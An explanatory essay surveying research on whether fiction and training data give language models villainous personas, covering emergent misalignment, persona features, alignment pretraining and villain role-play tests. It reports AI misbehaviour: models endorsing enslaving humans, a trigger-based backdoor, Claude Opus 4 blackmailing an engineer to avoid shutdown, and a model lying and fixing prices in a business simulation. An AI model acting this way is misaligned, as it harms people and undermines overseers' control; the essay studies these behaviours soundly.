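If training shapes a model's goals more than capability does, its training text may matter a great deal. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which includes Moriarty, HAL 9000 and thousands of other villains. There is good evidence that models learn such characters and can come to speak as them, but much weaker evidence that fiction causes models to misbehave.

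### How a model learns characters

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict how a piece of text continues. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what David wants and what he might do about it. After learning from millions of stories, speeches and online arguments, it can imitate a wide range of characters, or personas. These include villains such as Iago, whose next line is hard to predict without some grasp of malice.

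Developers then train the model on conversations between a user and an assistant, and reward the answers they like. In Marks and colleagues' view, this stage refines one persona, the Assistant, using characters the model has already learned. A user is then talking to something like a character in a story the model is writing.

Because the Assistant is an AI, the model may draw on what people have written about AIs. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, it continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged this goal, but Bostrom's paperclip-making AI appears in much writing about AI. The researchers' words already implied a secret goal, so the answer isn't evidence that Claude had one. It does suggest that the model draws on writing about AI when it has to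 invent a goal.

Marks and colleagues aren't sure how much of a model's behaviour the persona explains. The model may do nothing but simulate the Assistant, or it may have aims of its own and play the Assistant only while that serves them. In the second case, a pleasant character would offer little reassurance.

### From insecure code to malicious answers

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a small amount of training can make an AI model act something like a villain. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer didn't mention. None of these examples was about hurting people. When the researchers then asked about other subjects, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. When asked whom it would invite to a dinner party, it once chose Joseph Goebbels, Hermann Göring and Heinrich Himmler and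 called them misunderstood geniuses.

The retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers selected, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6%. A later version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports rates of up to 50% in some models. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

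In the most informative control, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a harmless purpose, such as a computer security class. The model trained on this data didn't become broadly misaligned. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger, and it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions only when the trigger was there.

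Marks and colleagues explain the control by asking what sort of character would give each answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one programmer in 1,000 is malicious, that malicious programmers put flaws in half their programs, and that decent programmers accidentally put flaws in 1% of theirs. The chance that a programmer is malicious rises from 0.1% to about 5% after one flawed program, 71% after two, and 99% after three. If the user asked for flaws, both kinds of programmer would supply them, so the chance stays at 0.1%.

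Training doesn't literally carry out this calculation, and a model that still answers normally 80% of the time has not settled on one character. The effect also varies from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the harmful training could help predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards. This fits the idea that such training brings out something already in the model.

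### The persona inside the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for that something in GPT-4o. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* first shows that bad advice has the same effect as bad code. They trained separate copies of the model on wrong answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct advice didn't do this. The study's measure of misalignment includes promoting crime as well as expressing a wish to harm or control people, so a high score doesn't always mean malevolence.

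The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active "features" out of, in this case, 2.1 million. To interpret a feature, they checked which texts activated it most. They picked 1,000 features that had become more active after the bad training and tested what each one does by steering the model:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the model's internal activity, d is the direction that represents the feature, and α is a number that sets how much of d to add. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it.

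The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. Several other important features involve sarcasm, including that of fictional characters. In a separate experiment, researchers rewarded one version of a reasoning model for insecure code, and its written reasoning mentioned a "bad boy persona".

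Further training on only about 120 examples of secure code cut the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous case. A similar amount of correct health advice cut the rate to 0.5%, although the advice had nothing to do with code. Wang and colleagues warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove.

Training on a few thousand examples gave GPT-4o a malicious character, and training on about 120 more removed it. Like the other retraining experiments, this counts against the idea that a model's intelligence determines its goals. But nasty answers to short questions, even in a comically evil voice, don't show that the model has a stable final goal or would pursue an evil plan for weeks.

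### Does the persona come from fiction?

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to trace such features back to the kind of text that might have produced them. They trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, compared with under 1% after harmless training. In Google's Gemma 3, strengthening a single feature raised the rate to 62% without any harmful training.

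The researchers ran a million web pages through the models to find the pages that most activated the harmful features. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains on fan sites, first-person accounts of abuse, sarcastic posts and political opinion pieces. Training a model on these pages should have made it behave like a villain if reading about villains were enough to do so. The table gives the results for Gemma 3, with the highest rate of misalignment in each of the last three rows.

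| Training material | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice | 0% | 1–2% |
| Subtly harmful advice | 25–35% | 4–7% |
| Human-written pages that activate the "harmful persona" feature | 4.6% | 32% |
| Questions and answers that an AI model wrote from those pages | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Questions and answers that an AI model wrote from random pages | 4.0% | Similar to the row above |

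The human-written pages mostly made the model incoherent. Their content had a clear effect only after an AI model had turned it into answers for an assistant to give. Questions and answers based on these pages caused more misalignment than those based on random pages. Vetter and colleagues suggest that harmful training may attach an existing character to the Assistant rather than create a new one.

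This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the theory, in which a model trained on stories about a villain imitates the villain. Fiction could still play a role, because training a finished model on a thousand pages is very different from training it on millions while it is still learning what characters are. The researchers also couldn't inspect the models' real training data, so they used a public collection of web pages instead.

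### Training on stories about hostile AI

A better but more expensive test is to change a model's training data from the beginning. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on similar text with most discussion of AI removed. Two others were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% extra documents written by AI models, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. These documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and film summaries.

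The models then answered 4,174 questions, each with a good option and a bad one. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The extra documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any safety training.

| What the model read | Questions with matching extra documents | Questions without them |
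|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about good AIs | 9% | 6% |

What models read about AI clearly affects their choices. The results are weaker evidence about the effect of villains, because the filter removed ordinary discussion of AI along with characters like HAL. It flagged about 9% of the pretraining text. The extra documents about bad AIs made little difference, and none on the second set of questions. A model that guessed would choose the bad option half the time, so a rate of 51% is weak evidence of malevolent goals. However, when the researchers added such documents only at the very end of pretraining, the rate on the first set rose to 73.5%, well above chance.

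Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training, including safety training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about good AIs chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model that had read more about bad AIs now behaved better than the ordinary one. Perhaps safety training works better on a model that already has a clear idea of bad behaviour.

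Removing text about AI didn't improve everything either. Before safety training, the filtered model scored higher than the ordinary one on questions about dark triad traits. Tice and colleagues think this is because it had learned little about how an AI should behave, which brought its answers closer to random.

The documents about good AIs changed the models' choices far more than their capability. After the full training, the model trained on them throughout averaged 45% on seven capability tests, compared with 49% for the ordinary model. This supports the same conclusion as the OpenAI study, with the advantage that the models differed from the start.

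But these are small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the researchers lacked the resources to train each one several times to measure how much the results vary by chance. Model size may matter a lot. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of a model's training documents. They compared adding the comments throughout pretraining with adding them only near the end. On unfamiliar moral dilemmas, adding them throughout did better by about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points in one with 3 billion, which was also trained on five times as much text. Tice and colleagues found that late additions worked about as well as early ones, so it isn't yet clear when a model's character forms.

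### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail people?

The best-known claim about fiction and AI concerns a test in which Claude reads a company's emails and learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials. The model used blackmail to avoid being shut down, so the blackmail was instrumental rather than a sign of malevolence.

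In a longer technical post, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mainly blame gaps in Claude's safety training. Nearly all of it had involved ordinary chat, while the test had Claude acting on its own with software tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations like this, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and doing what an AI in such a story would do. They write that it "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests the safety training was partly tied to the character of Claude.

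The public heard a stronger version of this claim in headlines such as Leistner's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026). Kutasov and colleagues don't report training a model without science fiction to see whether the blackmail stopped. In one experiment, they instead added documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

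This shows that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but not that stories caused the bad behaviour in the first place. Training material without stories also worked. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, which cut misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to about 3% or less. Training on examples of Claude resisting temptation in scenarios much like the tests cut it only to 15%. Learning to give reasons seems to have mattered more than seeing examples of good behaviour.

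Tice and colleagues tried public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but it helped far less than documents about specific dilemmas. The Anthropic stories may have worked better because they describe the AI's reasons and inner life, or because Claude is a much larger model. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories matter.

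Fiction is therefore a plausible source of some bad behaviour in AI models, but nobody has shown that it is the main one. The training data also includes news reports, AI safety research and examples of ordinary human nastiness, and developers can accidentally reward bad behaviour during training.

### Can models play villains on request?

Models that know so many villains might be expected to play them well. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this with 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Each model received a description of a character and a scene to continue. An AI judge then looked for anything out of character and rated each lapse from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

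S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T,

where D is the total of those ratings, M is the worst one and T is the number of times the character speaks. With two lapses, rated 3 and 2, over four speeches, a model would get 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.8.

The average was 3.21 for moral paragons such as Jean Valjean, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains such as Joffrey. Most of the drop is between the flawed characters and the egoists. The models therefore seem to have more trouble with selfishness in general than with the added malevolence of villains.

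The judge deducted slightly more points for portrayals of hypocritical, deceitful and selfish villains than for those of villains with other traits. Models often had villains shout instead of scheme. In one scene, a queen who is a master of manipulation tries to get into a rival's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had her hurl insults at him, and he responded with threats and shoving.

Stronger models weren't noticeably better at playing villains. Yi and colleagues list 18 models' scores as villains and on Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between chatbots, and the correlation between the two is about 0.04. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was the best villain but only tenth on Arena. One version of Claude Opus 4.1 shared first place on Arena but came fourteenth as a villain. Letting models reason before they answered didn't improve their performance as villains either.

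Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages deceit even in a story. This explanation is plausible, but they compared finished models from different companies rather than the same model before and after safety training. Their results also depend on an AI judge, whose scores may be biased toward certain ways of writing villains' dialogue.

A model that plays villains poorly may still be able to deceive people. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations, although its task didn't involve playing a villain.
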